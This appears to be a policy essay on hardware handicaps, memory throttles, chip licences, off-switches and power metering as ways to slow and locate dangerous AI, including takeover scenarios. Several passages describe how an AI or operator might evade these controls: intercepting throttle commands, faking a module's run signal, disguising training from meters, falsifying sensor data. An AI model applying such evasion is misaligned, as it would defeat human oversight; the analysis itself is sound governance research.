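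Raising a chip's voltage makes it waste energy, but only to a limited extent. Energy use grows with the square of the voltage, so 20 per cent more voltage means 44 per cent more energy, and making a chip use ten times the energy would take 3.2 times the normal voltage. The insulating layers inside a modern transistor are a nanometre or two thick and would break down long before that. Even a modest increase in voltage ages a chip faster and increases its leakage, and both effects get worse as the chip heats up. The practical limit is probably about 1.5 times the normal energy. Higher voltage also lets transistors switch faster, so an owner who could raise the clock speed would offset part of the handicap.

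Using an older manufacturing process puts less stress on the chip. The larger transistors use more energy because they have more capacitance and need more voltage, but they spread their heat over a wider area, and factories have had years to remove the defects. The loss of efficiency is harder to estimate. At the doubling time of 2.29 years that Burns cites for computations per kilowatt-hour, making a chip a hundred times less efficient would mean going back about 15 years, to roughly when 28-nanometre chips came into production.

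That figure is almost certainly too high for AI, because it includes gains that came from better design rather than better manufacturing. A rule that limited only manufacturing would still let designers use modern designs on older processes. Ardestani and colleagues report that the GB200 does twice as much work per watt as the H100, though both are made on closely related versions of one process. Google's first Tensor Processing Unit, a 28-nanometre accelerator from 2015, could do 92 trillion operations per second on 8-bit whole numbers with a power rating of 75 watts. A B200 does only about four times as many 8-bit operations per watt. The Google chip had slow memory and couldn't train models, so the comparison makes it look better than it was, but a 28-nanometre rule might reduce the efficiency of AI arithmetic by a factor much nearer 4 than 100.

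Leaving out the circuits for short numbers could have a larger effect. *AI Application Benchmarking* lists the H100, rated at 700 watts, at 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers but only 67 trillion on 64-bit numbers. A chip with only the 64-bit circuits would therefore run at about a fifteenth of the speed and use about 15 times as much energy per operation. It would get no hotter than an ordinary H100 and should last as long, and scientists who need 64-bit precision for their simulations would lose little. Programmers could recover part of the loss by packing several short numbers into one long one, so the actual penalty would be less than 15-fold.

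Designers can handicap a chip by any amount by making it do useless work. For a tenfold handicap, the chip does nine pointless operations alongside each useful one. No existing chip cooling system could remove ten times the usual heat, so in practice the owner would accept a tenth of the usual speed on useful work. The chip would then wear out no faster than any other chip running at full load, but it would do a tenth as much useful work in its lifetime. A smaller handicap could even benefit the owner if the extra operations were used to catch errors. Some aircraft and spacecraft computers do this by performing each calculation three times and taking a majority vote, which roughly triples the energy used.

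A short program can make chips waste a lot of electricity, and Meta already runs one. During training, thousands of chips work and pause in unison, and the resulting swings in power can endanger the grid. Meta's engineers fill the pauses with meaningless arithmetic that draws nearly 800 watts per GPU. The program yields whenever real work needs the same circuits, so it reduces performance by less than 3 per cent, and a single software setting turns it on. A safety handicap would instead have to waste power during every useful operation and have no setting that turns it off.

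People have made computers do extra work on purpose before. In 1992 the computer scientists Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed making the sender of each email do a small amount of otherwise pointless computing. This would take too little time to bother an ordinary person but would add up for someone sending millions of messages. Bitcoin applies the same idea, called proof-of-work, to its public ledger of payments. To add a block of payments, a computer must find a number that passes a test, which it can do only by trial and error. About every two weeks, Bitcoin's software adjusts the test's difficulty so that the whole network takes about ten minutes per block, however efficient the machines have become.

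A self-adjusting handicap of this kind would stay effective as chips and software improved, unlike the fixed ones in the previous section. But proof-of-work depends on other people checking the answer and rejecting any block without a valid one. An AI's output is useful to its owner whether or not anyone else accepts it, so the hardware would have to enforce the waste.

### Throttling the memory

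Slowing a chip is easier to engineer than making it waste energy, and Ma and Forzani have a circuit-level design that does this by restricting the chip's memory. A GPU has a large but relatively slow main memory, a smaller and faster L2 cache that serves the whole chip, and a small shared memory inside each processing core. The team considered many ways to restrict these and chose four, three in the L2 cache and one in the shared memory.

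The four affect the two stages of answering a request differently. A language model reads a prompt by processing all the tokens together and uses each piece of data many times, so it needs a large cache that delivers data quickly. It generates text one token at a time and reuses little data, so this stage is sensitive to how long each piece of data takes to arrive. The table shows how much speed is lost when each resource falls to an eighth of normal or, for the delay, when the wait becomes eight times as long.

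| What the throttle does | Loss when reading a prompt | Loss when generating text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stops most of the L2 cache taking in new data | 80% | 3% |
| Holds up each request to the L2 cache | 3% | 80% |
| Limits how often the L2 cache sends data back | 66% | 19% |
| Lets fewer sections of shared memory work at once | 63% | 17% |

An 80 per cent loss makes the work take five times as long. Suppose a model needs one second to read a prompt and nine to write its answer. Shrinking the cache lengthens the total from 10 seconds to about 14, while delaying the cache lengthens it to 46. An authority that wanted to slow a chatbot's replies would therefore use the delay. The delay would do little against a model reading a huge stack of documents, or against a server generating text for hundreds of users at once, because large batches make generation behave more like prompt reading. In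 the simulations, this shift occurred when around 512 to 1,024 tokens were processed together.

Slowing a clock would have been simpler. Cutting the clock of the chip's internal network to an eighth reduced prompt-reading speed by 87 per cent, more than any of the chosen throttles did. The team decided against this method because it slows everything on the chip, and they wanted other customers' work to continue. Five of the six ordinary GPU programs they tested, which included graphics and scientific ones, slowed far less than the AI did under all four memory throttles. The exception was a physics simulation that relies heavily on shared memory.

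The throttles would add very little circuitry to a modern accelerator, which has tens of billions of transistors. The throttle that shrinks the cache needs about 5,000 flip-flops (circuits that each store one bit), the two other cache throttles need a little over 10,000 each, and the shared-memory throttle needs none. During prompt reading, the shared-memory throttle settled at its new speed within about 5,000 clock cycles, and the limit on the cache's replies within 5,000 to 7,000. Shrinking the cache took about 80,000 cycles, because data already in the blocked part stays usable until other data replaces it. At the A100's clock speed of 1,410 megahertz, 80,000 cycles last about 57 microseconds. (The paper gives 50 milliseconds, which appears to be a mistake.) Checking that a command to throttle is genuine would probably take longer than the throttling itself.

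All these results come from a simulator set up to resemble Nvidia's A100. Ma and Forzani expect newer chips to behave similarly because they also depend on caches and shared memory, but they did not simulate one, and nobody has built the throttle into a real chip. They report no power measurements, since the design limits speed and not energy. The throttle might still waste some energy. On the H200, Ma and colleagues (a different Ma) found that cutting the clock speed fivefold reduced power only by a factor of about 1.5. If a memory throttle slowed generation fivefold and reduced power by the same factor of 1.5, each token would take more than three times the energy. That is a guess, since a chip waiting for its cache may draw less power than one with a slow clock.

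Ma and Forzani assume that nobody can alter the circuits, but that the AI may control the host computer, run any code and rewrite its own programs, and that a hostile person may have the chip in hand. Even then, no software can access the throttle. The throttle still needs a trigger, which could be a detector on the chip that recognises dangerous behaviour or a cryptographically signed message from a trusted authority. The detector would require advances in understanding what goes on inside AI models, and the AI or its owner might try to intercept the message.

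### Where in the machine the limit would sit

The same limit can be trivial or very hard to remove, depending on where it is installed. Today's power caps are easy to remove because they are set in software, and anyone with administrator rights on the computer, including an AI, can change them with a command. Colangelo and colleagues, for example, set theirs with a single command at the start of each run. Software limits are also the quickest to install, because they work on chips already in use, and the easiest to correct. Meta's program Dimmer checks the load on the site's electrical equipment every second and lowers the power caps of the GPUs that equipment supplies when the seven-second average approaches 97 per cent of the equipment's rating.

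Firmware on the chip reads the power cap, compares it with the measured power draw and adjusts the clock speed. The manufacturer could set a maximum in this firmware that no command from the host computer could exceed. Chips can refuse new firmware that lacks the manufacturer's digital signature, so an intruder would need to find a flaw in the signature check or obtain the signing key. The manufacturer could still tighten or relax the limit on chips it had sold years earlier. This would let it correct a badly chosen limit, but someone who stole the key or pressured the company could also get the limit changed.

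A separate security module could enforce the limit instead of the firmware that runs everything else. It would be a small processor, on the accelerator or beside it, with its own protected memory and keys. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists parts that such a system might use, including secure meters, a real-time clock and counters that can only go up. A meter would let the module cap the total number of operations or kilowatt-hours, and a counter would stop an owner from using the same allowance twice. Because the module does only a few jobs, engineers can examine it more thoroughly than a large body of firmware. The connection between the module and the rest of the chip would then be the obvious target for an attack. If the module only sends a "run" signal, someone with the right equipment might be able to fake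 it.

Fixed circuitry avoids that connection, because the limit is built into the circuits that do the computing. No update can give a 28-nanometre chip smaller transistors, or add 16-bit circuits to a chip that lacks them. A permanent handicap would therefore be most secure in fixed circuitry. It would also be the slowest to introduce, since it applies only to chips not yet designed. Any error would last as long as the hardware. Ma and Forzani's throttle combines the two approaches, using fixed circuits to slow the chip and an adjustable command to set how much.

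Circuit breakers outside the computers already limit how much power every data centre can draw, without relying on software. At Meta's site, a power panel can tolerate a 10 per cent overload for 17 minutes but a 40 per cent overload for only 60 seconds before its breaker trips. However, breakers limit the total power for a row of racks and don't control which chips use it or how efficiently.

### Licences and off-switches

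Under what O'Gara and colleagues call offline licensing, a high-performance chip works only while it holds a valid, cryptographically signed licence. The chip does not need to stay connected to the internet, because its owner can load a new licence when the old one runs out. A licence might last until a set date or cover a set number of operations. Running at full speed, the invented chip would use up a licence for 10^21 operations in about eleven and a half days.

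If a chip slows down only on command, an AI or its owner can keep it running at full speed by blocking the command. Requiring a licence that must be renewed avoids this, because the chip stops if the owner blocks the renewal. However, honest users' chips also stop whenever the issuing office makes a mistake. As a compromise, unlicensed chips could run at an eighth of their full speed, so that essential services could continue slowly.

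*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* proposes spreading thousands of independent security blocks throughout the accelerator's working circuits, each of which checks the chip's licence. An attacker would have to defeat a great many blocks instead of a single module. Each block also generates a random number that the licence must match, so a copy of an old licence doesn't work.

An owner can compensate for limits on single chips by connecting more of them. Five chips slowed to a fifth of their speed can together match one unrestricted chip, if the work divides neatly. O'Gara and colleagues therefore also discuss encrypting the links between accelerators, which could restrict how many work together. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, add the idea of shutting down a whole cluster, remotely or automatically, once it passes a threshold.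 They mention 10^20 operations per second, a figure from regulatory proposals that would allow a cluster of 100,000 of the invented chips. They accept that many of these mechanisms are not ready to deploy, particularly those that require changes to hardware.

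## Would energy-hungry hardware slow a dangerous AI down?

Suppose every accelerator used ten times as much energy per operation and nobody had found a way around this. A site with a fixed electricity supply would do a tenth as many operations per second. An AI running there could run a tenth as many copies of itself, the same number at a tenth of the speed, or something in between. It would also spread more slowly, because each extra copy would need ten times as much power.

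Slowing an AI down would give people time to notice that it was misbehaving, or improving faster than expected, and to respond. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies have asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that becomes necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). In an essay on restraint, Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, gives the basic reason for wanting this option, which is that making each generation of AI safe takes time, even if AIs do most of the safety research. Carlsmith isn't arguing for wasteful chips, but they would be one way to get that time.

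### Copies per gigawatt

If one copy of a powerful AI runs on eight 1,000-watt chips, and cooling and other overheads add 30 per cent, the copy draws 8 × 1,000 × 1.3 watts, or 10.4 kilowatts. (*Sustainable AI Training via Hardware-Software Co-Design* (2025) gives 10 to 60 per cent as the typical range for overheads.) A gigawatt can then power about 96,000 copies. If the hardware needed ten times as much power to do the same work, each copy would draw 104 kilowatts, and a gigawatt could power about 9,600.

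Even on energy-hungry hardware, 9,600 copies working at human speed do the work of about 40,000 full-time employees, because they run all 168 hours of the week and an employee works about 40. Without the hardware handicap, the site does the work of 400,000.

The original example probably assumes too little power overhead. At the 2,500 watts per chip estimated earlier for a real gigawatt site, the totals fall to 50,000 copies at the unrestricted site and 5,000 at the handicapped one. The assumption that each copy needs eight chips to itself matters far more. Real servers handle many requests at once, and the uncertainty about how many AIs fit on a server is larger than the tenfold handicap. If each group of eight chips can handle fifty tasks in parallel, the handicapped site in the original example runs 480,000 tasks, five times the number of copies at the unrestricted site.

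If the AI keeps all its copies running at a lower speed, they may still be fast by human standards. The model that Luo and colleagues tested on two GPUs wrote about 48 tokens per second, roughly 16 times as fast as a person talks. At a tenth of that speed, it would still write faster than a person talks.

### How much time it might buy

Cutting computing tenfold would probably slow AI research by less than tenfold, since researchers also depend on ideas and can drop their least useful experiments. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models an AI company from when AI has taken over programming until it surpasses top human experts at nearly everything. In the paper's numerical scenario, the speed of research rises with the square root of the computing devoted to it, so a tenfold cut slows research by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. The company's computing doubles every six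 months, and without a cut the period lasts 18 months. Putting a permanent tenfold cut into Gan's equations lengthens the period to about 33 months, and a hundredfold cut lengthens it to about 51.

Most of those extra 15 months come early. A milestone due in month 6 arrives more than eight months late, and the remaining year of development adds less than seven more. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* criticises constant limits on research computing for the same reason. The group, which forecasts AI progress, would prefer the delay to come later, when AI is more dangerous and more useful for safety research.

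A fixed handicap reduces the amount of computing once, and then growth resumes. A power ceiling that held for years could do more, because it would slow the growth itself. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models the length of the tasks that AI can complete half the time, measured by how long they take a person. In the model, halving the growth rate of computing also halves the growth rate of this length. Using OpenAI's spending forecasts, the model projects that AI will be able to do month-long tasks in 2033, rather than in 2029 as the past trend would suggest. It assumes that better algorithms come from experiments that need computing, so the delay would be shorter if AI could improve itself through software alone.

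Extra time can also make things worse. In Gan's model, each step to a stronger AI adds some danger, and more builds up every month that a capable AI is in use. Slowing down leaves the first danger unchanged and increases the second. If safety research achieves nothing, a rule that stretches the period from 18 months to 30 raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. Gan took the starting figure of 75 per cent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, so the change is more informative than the level. Energy-hungry hardware might do somewhat better, because it would also reduce the number of copies in use, an effect the model ignores.

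Carlsmith thinks delay is usually worthwhile. It has a downside, because safe superintelligence might prevent deaths from disease or protect civilisation from other disasters. On rough figures for those risks, a year's delay must cut the risk of losing control of AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point to be worthwhile. That seems achievable for the first few years of delay, provided people use them for safety research.

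All of this assumes that everyone's chips have the handicap. If one country adopted a tenfold handicap and a rival with a tenth of its electricity did not, the rival would immediately match its computing.

### What it costs a developer

If electricity makes up a share s of the total cost of computing, a handicap of k multiplies that share by k and leaves the other costs alone. The total rises by a factor of

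1 + s(k − 1)

If s is 8 per cent and k is 10, costs rise by a factor of 1.72. The earlier estimate of s for a large American site was about 6 per cent, and the costs in *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) imply 5 to 8 per cent if the owner spreads the building cost over five years. At 5 per cent, the same tenfold handicap raises costs by a factor of only 1.45.

The formula leaves out the equipment that delivers the power and removes the heat. Engineers have to size this equipment for the largest load a site could ever draw, and *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026) treats that peak as the main driver of capital cost for every kind of power supply. If the equipment is a further share q of total cost and grows in proportion to power, the factor becomes

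1 + (s + q)(k − 1)

At the earlier estimate of $9 billion per gigawatt for buildings, electrical systems and cooling, q is about a quarter if the owner writes everything off over five years. It falls to about a tenth if these parts last fifteen years. With s at 8 per cent, a tenfold handicap then multiplies total cost by 2.6 to 4.

Many rich developers would probably pay the extra cost of energy-hungry hardware. The computing used in frontier training runs has grown about fivefold a year, largely because companies keep buying more hardware, so a fourfold price rise might set them back about a year. But even rich developers can't quickly buy nine extra gigawatts of power, so a handicap would slow them mainly through that shortage, and much less through the higher cost.

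### Cannell and his critics

How much energy-hungry hardware would slow an AI down depends on how tightly energy already constrains AI. Jacob Cannell, who helped build the GPU-rental company Vast.ai, debated this online with several other researchers in 2023. He disputed a scenario associated with MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which an AI slightly smarter than people rewrites its own code, becomes vastly more capable on the hardware it already has, and then defeats humanity. Cannell thought that neural networks were already close to the best available approach and that brains were close to the physical limits for machines of their kind. He concluded that an AI could become vastly more capable only by using far more hardware and energy.

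Oliver Habryka replied that a superintelligence could build a brain the size of a factory. People use only a tiny part of their energy supply to run their brains, so an AI could be much less efficient than a brain and still have plenty of power. Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads the AI Futures Project, pointed out that $2,000 a year was almost nothing to pay for running a human-level AI.

Cannell largely agreed about early AI. He accepted that energy was not "a taut constraint" on the first human-level systems, since their owners could make up for inefficiency by spending more. The worked example supports him. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for one copy costs about $7,300 a year, and hardware that used ten times as much energy would raise this to $73,000. That is less than many American programmers earn, and the AI can work around the clock.

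Cannell's doubts about scale now look weak. He estimated that a gigawatt could power about a million GPUs, but that such a site would cost over $100 billion and that Nvidia was making fewer than 100,000 top-end chips a year. Three years later, the largest AI site draws more than a gigawatt, and a site of that size holds about 400,000 much faster chips. He also doubted that 100,000 copies of a model trained at such a site could overpower humanity. That may still be right, but it was a judgement about the model's capability and had little to do with energy.

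Cannell and his critics disagreed more deeply about what comes later. Cannell held that an AI able to overpower humanity would need something like humanity's total intelligence, and a correspondingly large amount of energy. If chips are 20 times less efficient than brains, as estimated earlier, matching all eight billion people would take 3.2 terawatts. A handicap that made the chips another ten times less efficient would raise that to 32 terawatts, more than all the energy people now use in every form. If Cannell is right, a handicap could be a serious obstacle to the most powerful AI. His critics doubted that an AI would need to match everyone at once, and a few million fast, well-coordinated copies might well be enough.

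Cannell also expected electricity's share of the cost to grow. If chips stop improving, owners will keep them for longer, so the hardware will cost less per year while the power bill stays the same. If electricity makes up 50 per cent of the cost, a tenfold handicap multiplies the total by 5.5, before counting the extra equipment. On either side's view, a handicap is weakest when human-level AI first appears. By the time electricity makes up more of the cost, better software may have offset the handicap.

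### Slow, but just as clever

Handicapping a chip slows its computations but doesn't change their results. An AI that can design a dangerous virus in an hour on ordinary chips can design the same virus in ten hours on handicapped ones. A company could also train the same model, but a 100-day training run would take almost three years on the same power supply.

Slowing an AI down still helps against dangers that involve a race. Defenders have more time to repair software flaws if an attacking AI finds those flaws at a tenth of the rate, and regulators have more time to respond if each new generation of AI takes longer to arrive. Slowing an AI down helps much less when it needs only one good plan to do the damage.

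### Harmless uses and safer methods

An inefficient chip wastes as much energy on a weather forecast as on a cyberattack. Ma and Forzani designed a selective throttle that largely avoids this problem.

If the world supplied all the extra power, the environmental damage would be large. Running continuously, the 30 gigawatts of AI data centres in place at the end of 2025 would use about 1 per cent of the world's electricity, judging by the world total implied in *Sustainable AI Training via Hardware-Software Co-Design*. Making them all use ten times as much power would raise that to about 11 per cent. Assuming 0.45 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, roughly the world average, the increase would add about a billion tonnes of emissions a year, comparable to Japan's. Households and other businesses would compete for the same electricity, so their bills would probably rise until new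 power stations opened.

In practice nobody could supply that much power soon, so most of the computing would stop instead. This would avoid the emissions, but users would lose much of the value they get from AI services. In Gan's model, that value is proportional to the square root of the computing that customers receive, so a tenfold cut leaves them with 32 per cent of it, before counting the further loss from delayed improvements.

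Energy-hungry hardware could also discourage safer ways of building AI. Some precautions, such as running one AI to monitor another, use a lot of computing. The AI Futures Project wants rules that would push companies towards safer algorithms even when these are ten times less efficient. If the hardware also needed ten times as much energy for the same computation, such an algorithm would use a hundred times the energy that a less safe one uses on today's chips, and a company short of power might drop it first. *The Fatal AGI Hardware Gap* raises a less practical form of this worry, that a hardware limit might permit a dangerous AI and rule out a safe one.

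The same group's long list of things a government might regulate includes computing left idle or spent on proof-of-work, which would amount to a handicap. But the group recommends putting the computing to use. In one example, companies must devote at least 70 per cent of it to outside customers and 25 per cent to published safety research. Gan tested a version of this rule under ten sets of assumptions about how safety research works, and the chance of catastrophe fell by 15 to 71 percentage points. A government able to enforce such a rule would seem to have little reason to waste the electricity instead. A handicap makes more sense where nobody can check what a company's chips are doing.

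### What happens when the limit ends

A restriction can leave a hardware overhang, a stock of unused computing capacity that lets AI advance suddenly once the restriction ends. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a companion paper by Gan, models this for a company whose research is paused while its computing capacity keeps growing. If that capacity doubles every six months, the company has four times as much after a one-year pause. The AI Futures Project fears that the end of a long international agreement could set off very fast progress for this reason.

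The size of the jump depends on where engineers put the handicap. If it is in firmware, a single update could make every chip in the world ten times as efficient. A handicap in fixed circuits can't be removed this way, so owners have to wait for factories to make new chips. That makes a fixed handicap safer than a pause in this respect, but it would still leave a surplus of power and cooling. The owners of a site that had built up ten gigawatts for inefficient chips could fill it with ordinary ones as fast as they arrived.

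Rapid catching up isn't always harmful in Gan's model. A one-year pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe by almost 5 percentage points, even if safety research makes no progress, because the company afterwards spends less time at the most dangerous levels. A pause that starts after about month 13 raises that chance. Both results assume that a big step taken quickly is no more dangerous than the same step taken slowly, an assumption that people who worry about overhangs reject.

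Some people cite the overhang as a reason to race ahead, arguing that AI can't leap if it is always using most of the available hardware. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, rejects this. One reason it gives is that finishing a training run can free a great deal of hardware to run copies of the new model. A gigawatt site that had just trained the AI in the worked example could start 96,000 copies the next day. A handicap would cut this to 9,600, which would help if the first days after training are the dangerous ones.

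Scarce computing also gives researchers a stronger reason to find algorithms that need less of it. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue that if only hardware is limited, AI can still improve through algorithms, sometimes in sudden jumps. They therefore want to restrict some AI research as well. But testing new algorithms takes computing too. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* expresses doubt about caps in general, but says that caps at a tenth to a hundredth of the computing used for frontier models in 2025 might slow such research. A handicap of 10 to 100 would have cut computing by about that much in 2025, but frontier models now use more.

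### A handicap or a cap?

Governments could limit computation directly. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, proposes capping the total computation behind an AI's output, including its training, at 10^27 operations, and its running speed at 10^20 operations per second. Chips would help enforce both caps by metering computation and requiring permission from a remote authority. Scher and colleagues at MIRI would set a much lower cap on training, banning runs above 10^24 operations and monitoring those above 10^22. The MIRI hardware limit mentioned earlier, equivalent to 16 H100 chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025), would apply outside monitored sites.

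An energy handicap can't replace a cap on training, because the energy for a dangerous training run is too cheap. On the hypothetical 1,000-watt chip, at 40 per cent utilisation and with 30 per cent overhead, a training run of 10^24 operations takes about 900,000 kilowatt-hours, which cost $72,000 at 8 cents each. A tenfold handicap raises the cost to $720,000. Many companies and every government could pay that to train a model that Scher and colleagues would ban.

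The handicap comes closer to matching a speed limit. A gigawatt of invented chips does about 7.7 × 10^20 operations per second, almost eight times Aguirre's limit. A tenfold handicap cuts that to 7.7 × 10^19, which is below the limit, without any metering. But Aguirre's limit applies to each AI system separately, so a large site could still run many smaller systems at full speed under it. Someone could also get past the handicap by building a bigger site.

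Caps are easier on ordinary users, since training runs below 10^22 operations would need no permission. They are also easier to adjust. Aguirre admits that cheaper hardware and better algorithms will make his limits harder to maintain and perhaps less relevant, but the authority in charge could lower them. Changing a handicap built into fixed circuits would require replacing the chips.

A built-in handicap adds protection that doesn't depend on anyone's cooperation once the chip exists. A training cap does nothing about a dangerous model that a thief has already copied. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) notes that restrictions would then have to focus on the running of models. Aguirre's speed limit would do that as long as the metering worked and the authority kept control of it. If someone defeated the meter, a built-in handicap would still slow the stolen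 model, but only on chips that had the handicap. With a tenfold handicap, a thief with 10.4 kilowatts could still run one copy at a tenth of its normal speed.

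## Would a high power draw make an AI easier to find and switch off?

The thief would need 104 kilowatts to run that stolen copy at full speed on handicapped chips, more than a house can supply. The second safety argument for hardware that uses a lot of power is that a large electrical load needs a grid connection, transformers and cooling equipment, so inspectors can see it, a utility can meter it and somebody can cut it off. How much a handicap adds depends on the size of the AI.

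### One server, a hidden cluster and a gigawatt site

One copy of the AI in the earlier example, running on eight ordinary chips, draws 10.4 kilowatts, about as much as a fast home charger for an electric car. An American house with a 200-amp supply at 240 volts can draw up to 48 kilowatts. Unlike the charger, the copy runs continuously, so it uses about 91,000 kilowatt-hours a year, more than eight times as much as an average American home. The utility has a record of this use but no particular reason to look at it.

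With a tenfold handicap, the copy needs 104 kilowatts and, because of cooling, about 80 chips. The thief has to move to commercial premises, but the load attracts little attention there. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how to enforce international AI agreements, points out that a 100-kilowatt load looks like an ordinary mid-size business, of which there are millions. This much hardware fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

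A handicap makes more difference to a cluster running about 96 copies. On ordinary chips, the cluster draws one megawatt, and its cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital or a supermarket. On handicapped chips, it draws 10 megawatts, enough to make cooling towers worthwhile. A 10-megawatt data centre can fit into 2,000 square metres, and a row of towers beside a building that small looks odd from above. Only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 per cent of larger ones.

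Nobody needs a handicap to find a gigawatt site, because Epoch AI already tracks such sites from satellite images.

| What runs | Ordinary chips | Tenfold handicap | What the handicap changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 copy | 10.4 kW | 104 kW | Too big for a house, unremarkable for a business |
| 96 copies | 1 MW | 10 MW | Cooling becomes visible from above |
| 96,000 copies | 1 GW | 10 GW | Already easy to find |

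The operator of a hidden cluster could also keep the load small and accept less computing. An operator staying below 10 megawatts could run about 960 copies on ordinary chips, but only 96 at the same speed on handicapped ones. The handicap therefore reduces how much AI an operator can hide below a given detection limit. On the estimates given earlier, however, better software would undo a tenfold reduction in a year or two.

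### Searching for hidden sites

The 10-megawatt threshold comes largely from a single test. Joshua Clymer built a program that looks for data centres in satellite images, and Koopmanschap and Barten report that it found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample. It missed the four smaller sites, with capacities between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten give no false-alarm rate, so it is unclear how many buildings inspectors would visit that turned out not to be data centres. Intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

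Electricity records can also help locate data centres, because their load stays high around the clock while most commercial buildings use much less power at night. Smelters, paper mills, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines show the same pattern, and the United States alone has at least 137 large cryptocurrency mines. Koopmanschap and Barten cite one estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide exceed 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 exceed 0.1 megawatts. Those above 10 megawatts are few enough to check by hand. Searching the records also requires the utility's cooperation, which a government hiding its own project would not allow. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests that other countries might then get the data through espionage.

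The same paper considers infrared imaging particularly promising for finding concealed sites, because chips give off heat. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) are more cautious. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, they treat satellite images as a supplement to more robust methods, such as devices attached to the chips, interviews with staff and protection for whistleblowers.

A state could also generate its own power instead of using the grid. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 100,000 H100 chips draw about 130 megawatts, and notes that the reactors on some aircraft carriers can generate that much. A tenfold handicap would raise the load to 1.3 gigawatts. Generating that much would take a large civilian reactor, which would be far harder to hide. Without a handicap, Koopmanschap and Barten think a determined state might conceal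 between 10,000 and 100,000 such chips.

Sales records may reveal more than power draw does. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but its catalogue of large sites accounts for only 15 per cent of the chips.

### What a meter can tell

Once inspectors know about a site, they can put a meter on its electricity supply. During training, the site's power draw swings roughly once a second, each time the chips pause together to exchange results. Inference doesn't produce these regular swings, because requests arrive and finish at different times.

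Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a meter that follows this beat as it drifts. From five minutes of readings, it detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. With 288 five-minute periods in a day, a site that was not training AI would set off about three false alarms daily. Combining a whole day's readings reduced the false-alarm rate to about 0.1 per cent and still caught 87 per cent of the runs that used the best disguise the team found. In a small experiment, that disguise required 93 per cent more computing to train an equally good model.

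These results come from simulated power data. The meter identifies training only by the rhythm of its power draw, and some kinds of inference have a similar rhythm. Batteries are a more serious problem because a large enough one would flatten the signal completely, and a site may have one anyway to protect the grid. Inspectors would then have to put their meter between the battery and the chips.

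Measurements on real hardware are encouraging. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip. From five-second recordings, their software distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy. It detected only 48 to 88 per cent of training under the most effective disguise, but adding a further test raised this to at least 98 per cent. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent.

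Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used the chips' built-in sensors instead, on nine GPU models. They reached 98.2 per cent accuracy with a 3.06 per cent false positive rate, but only 43 to 87 per cent accuracy on the hardest disguised work. An operator who controls the software could also falsify the sensor readings, which is much harder with an outside probe.

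Both of these methods learn from examples of forbidden work. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead recorded a chip while it was idle or running inference, and flagged anything that looked different. The monitor flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second stretches of hidden training, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. That is a good result for one chip, but if each of the roughly 770,000 chips in the example's gigawatt site had its own monitor with the same error rate, the site would produce about 87,000 false alarms an hour. The monitor can also learn to treat training as normal if the operator secretly trains a model during the initial recording.

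A meter is much worse at measuring how much computing a site does. The energy per operation depends on the number format, the data and the voltage, all of which the operator controls. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured A100 chips to find how much hidden work a power reading could leave room for. In the worst case, the hidden work could equal 116 per cent of what the chip could do at full speed in the number format the operator had declared. The figure can exceed 100 because hidden work may use shorter numbers, which the chip processes faster. A schedule designed to hide work from the meter hid at least 41 per cent. Further checks, including rerunning the declared work, cut the worst case to about 6 per cent.

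An efficiency handicap would add to this uncertainty. If an operator secretly disabled a tenfold handicap, the chip could do ten times as many operations on the same power, and the meter would show no change.

None of these methods can distinguish dangerous from harmless inference. If a trained AI running on a declared server starts planning a cyberattack, its power draw may look like a busy chatbot's.

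### Cutting the supply

Governments already regulate who may connect to the grid, so they could attach safety conditions to the connection. An operator applying for a large supply might have to disclose who owns the site, who its customers are, whether it will train frontier models and how much backup power it has. The utility could withhold the connection, or a later expansion, until a safety authority had checked the answers. Once the site was running, the operator would report new chips and changes of use, and an unexplained rise in load would prompt an inspection. In an emergency, the authority could order curtailment, which means making the operator use less power or none. Grid engineers can't judge whether a model is dangerous, so somebody else would have to make that decision.

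Québec already does something like this with cryptocurrency. Its electricity company, Hydro-Québec, has a special tariff for businesses with at least 50 kilowatts of mining equipment. The company can make them cut their demand to 5 per cent of their recent peak, at two hours' notice, for up to 300 hours a year. A handicap would help a regulator who used such a threshold, because one copy of the AI in the example would draw well under 50 kilowatts on ordinary chips and well over that on handicapped ones.

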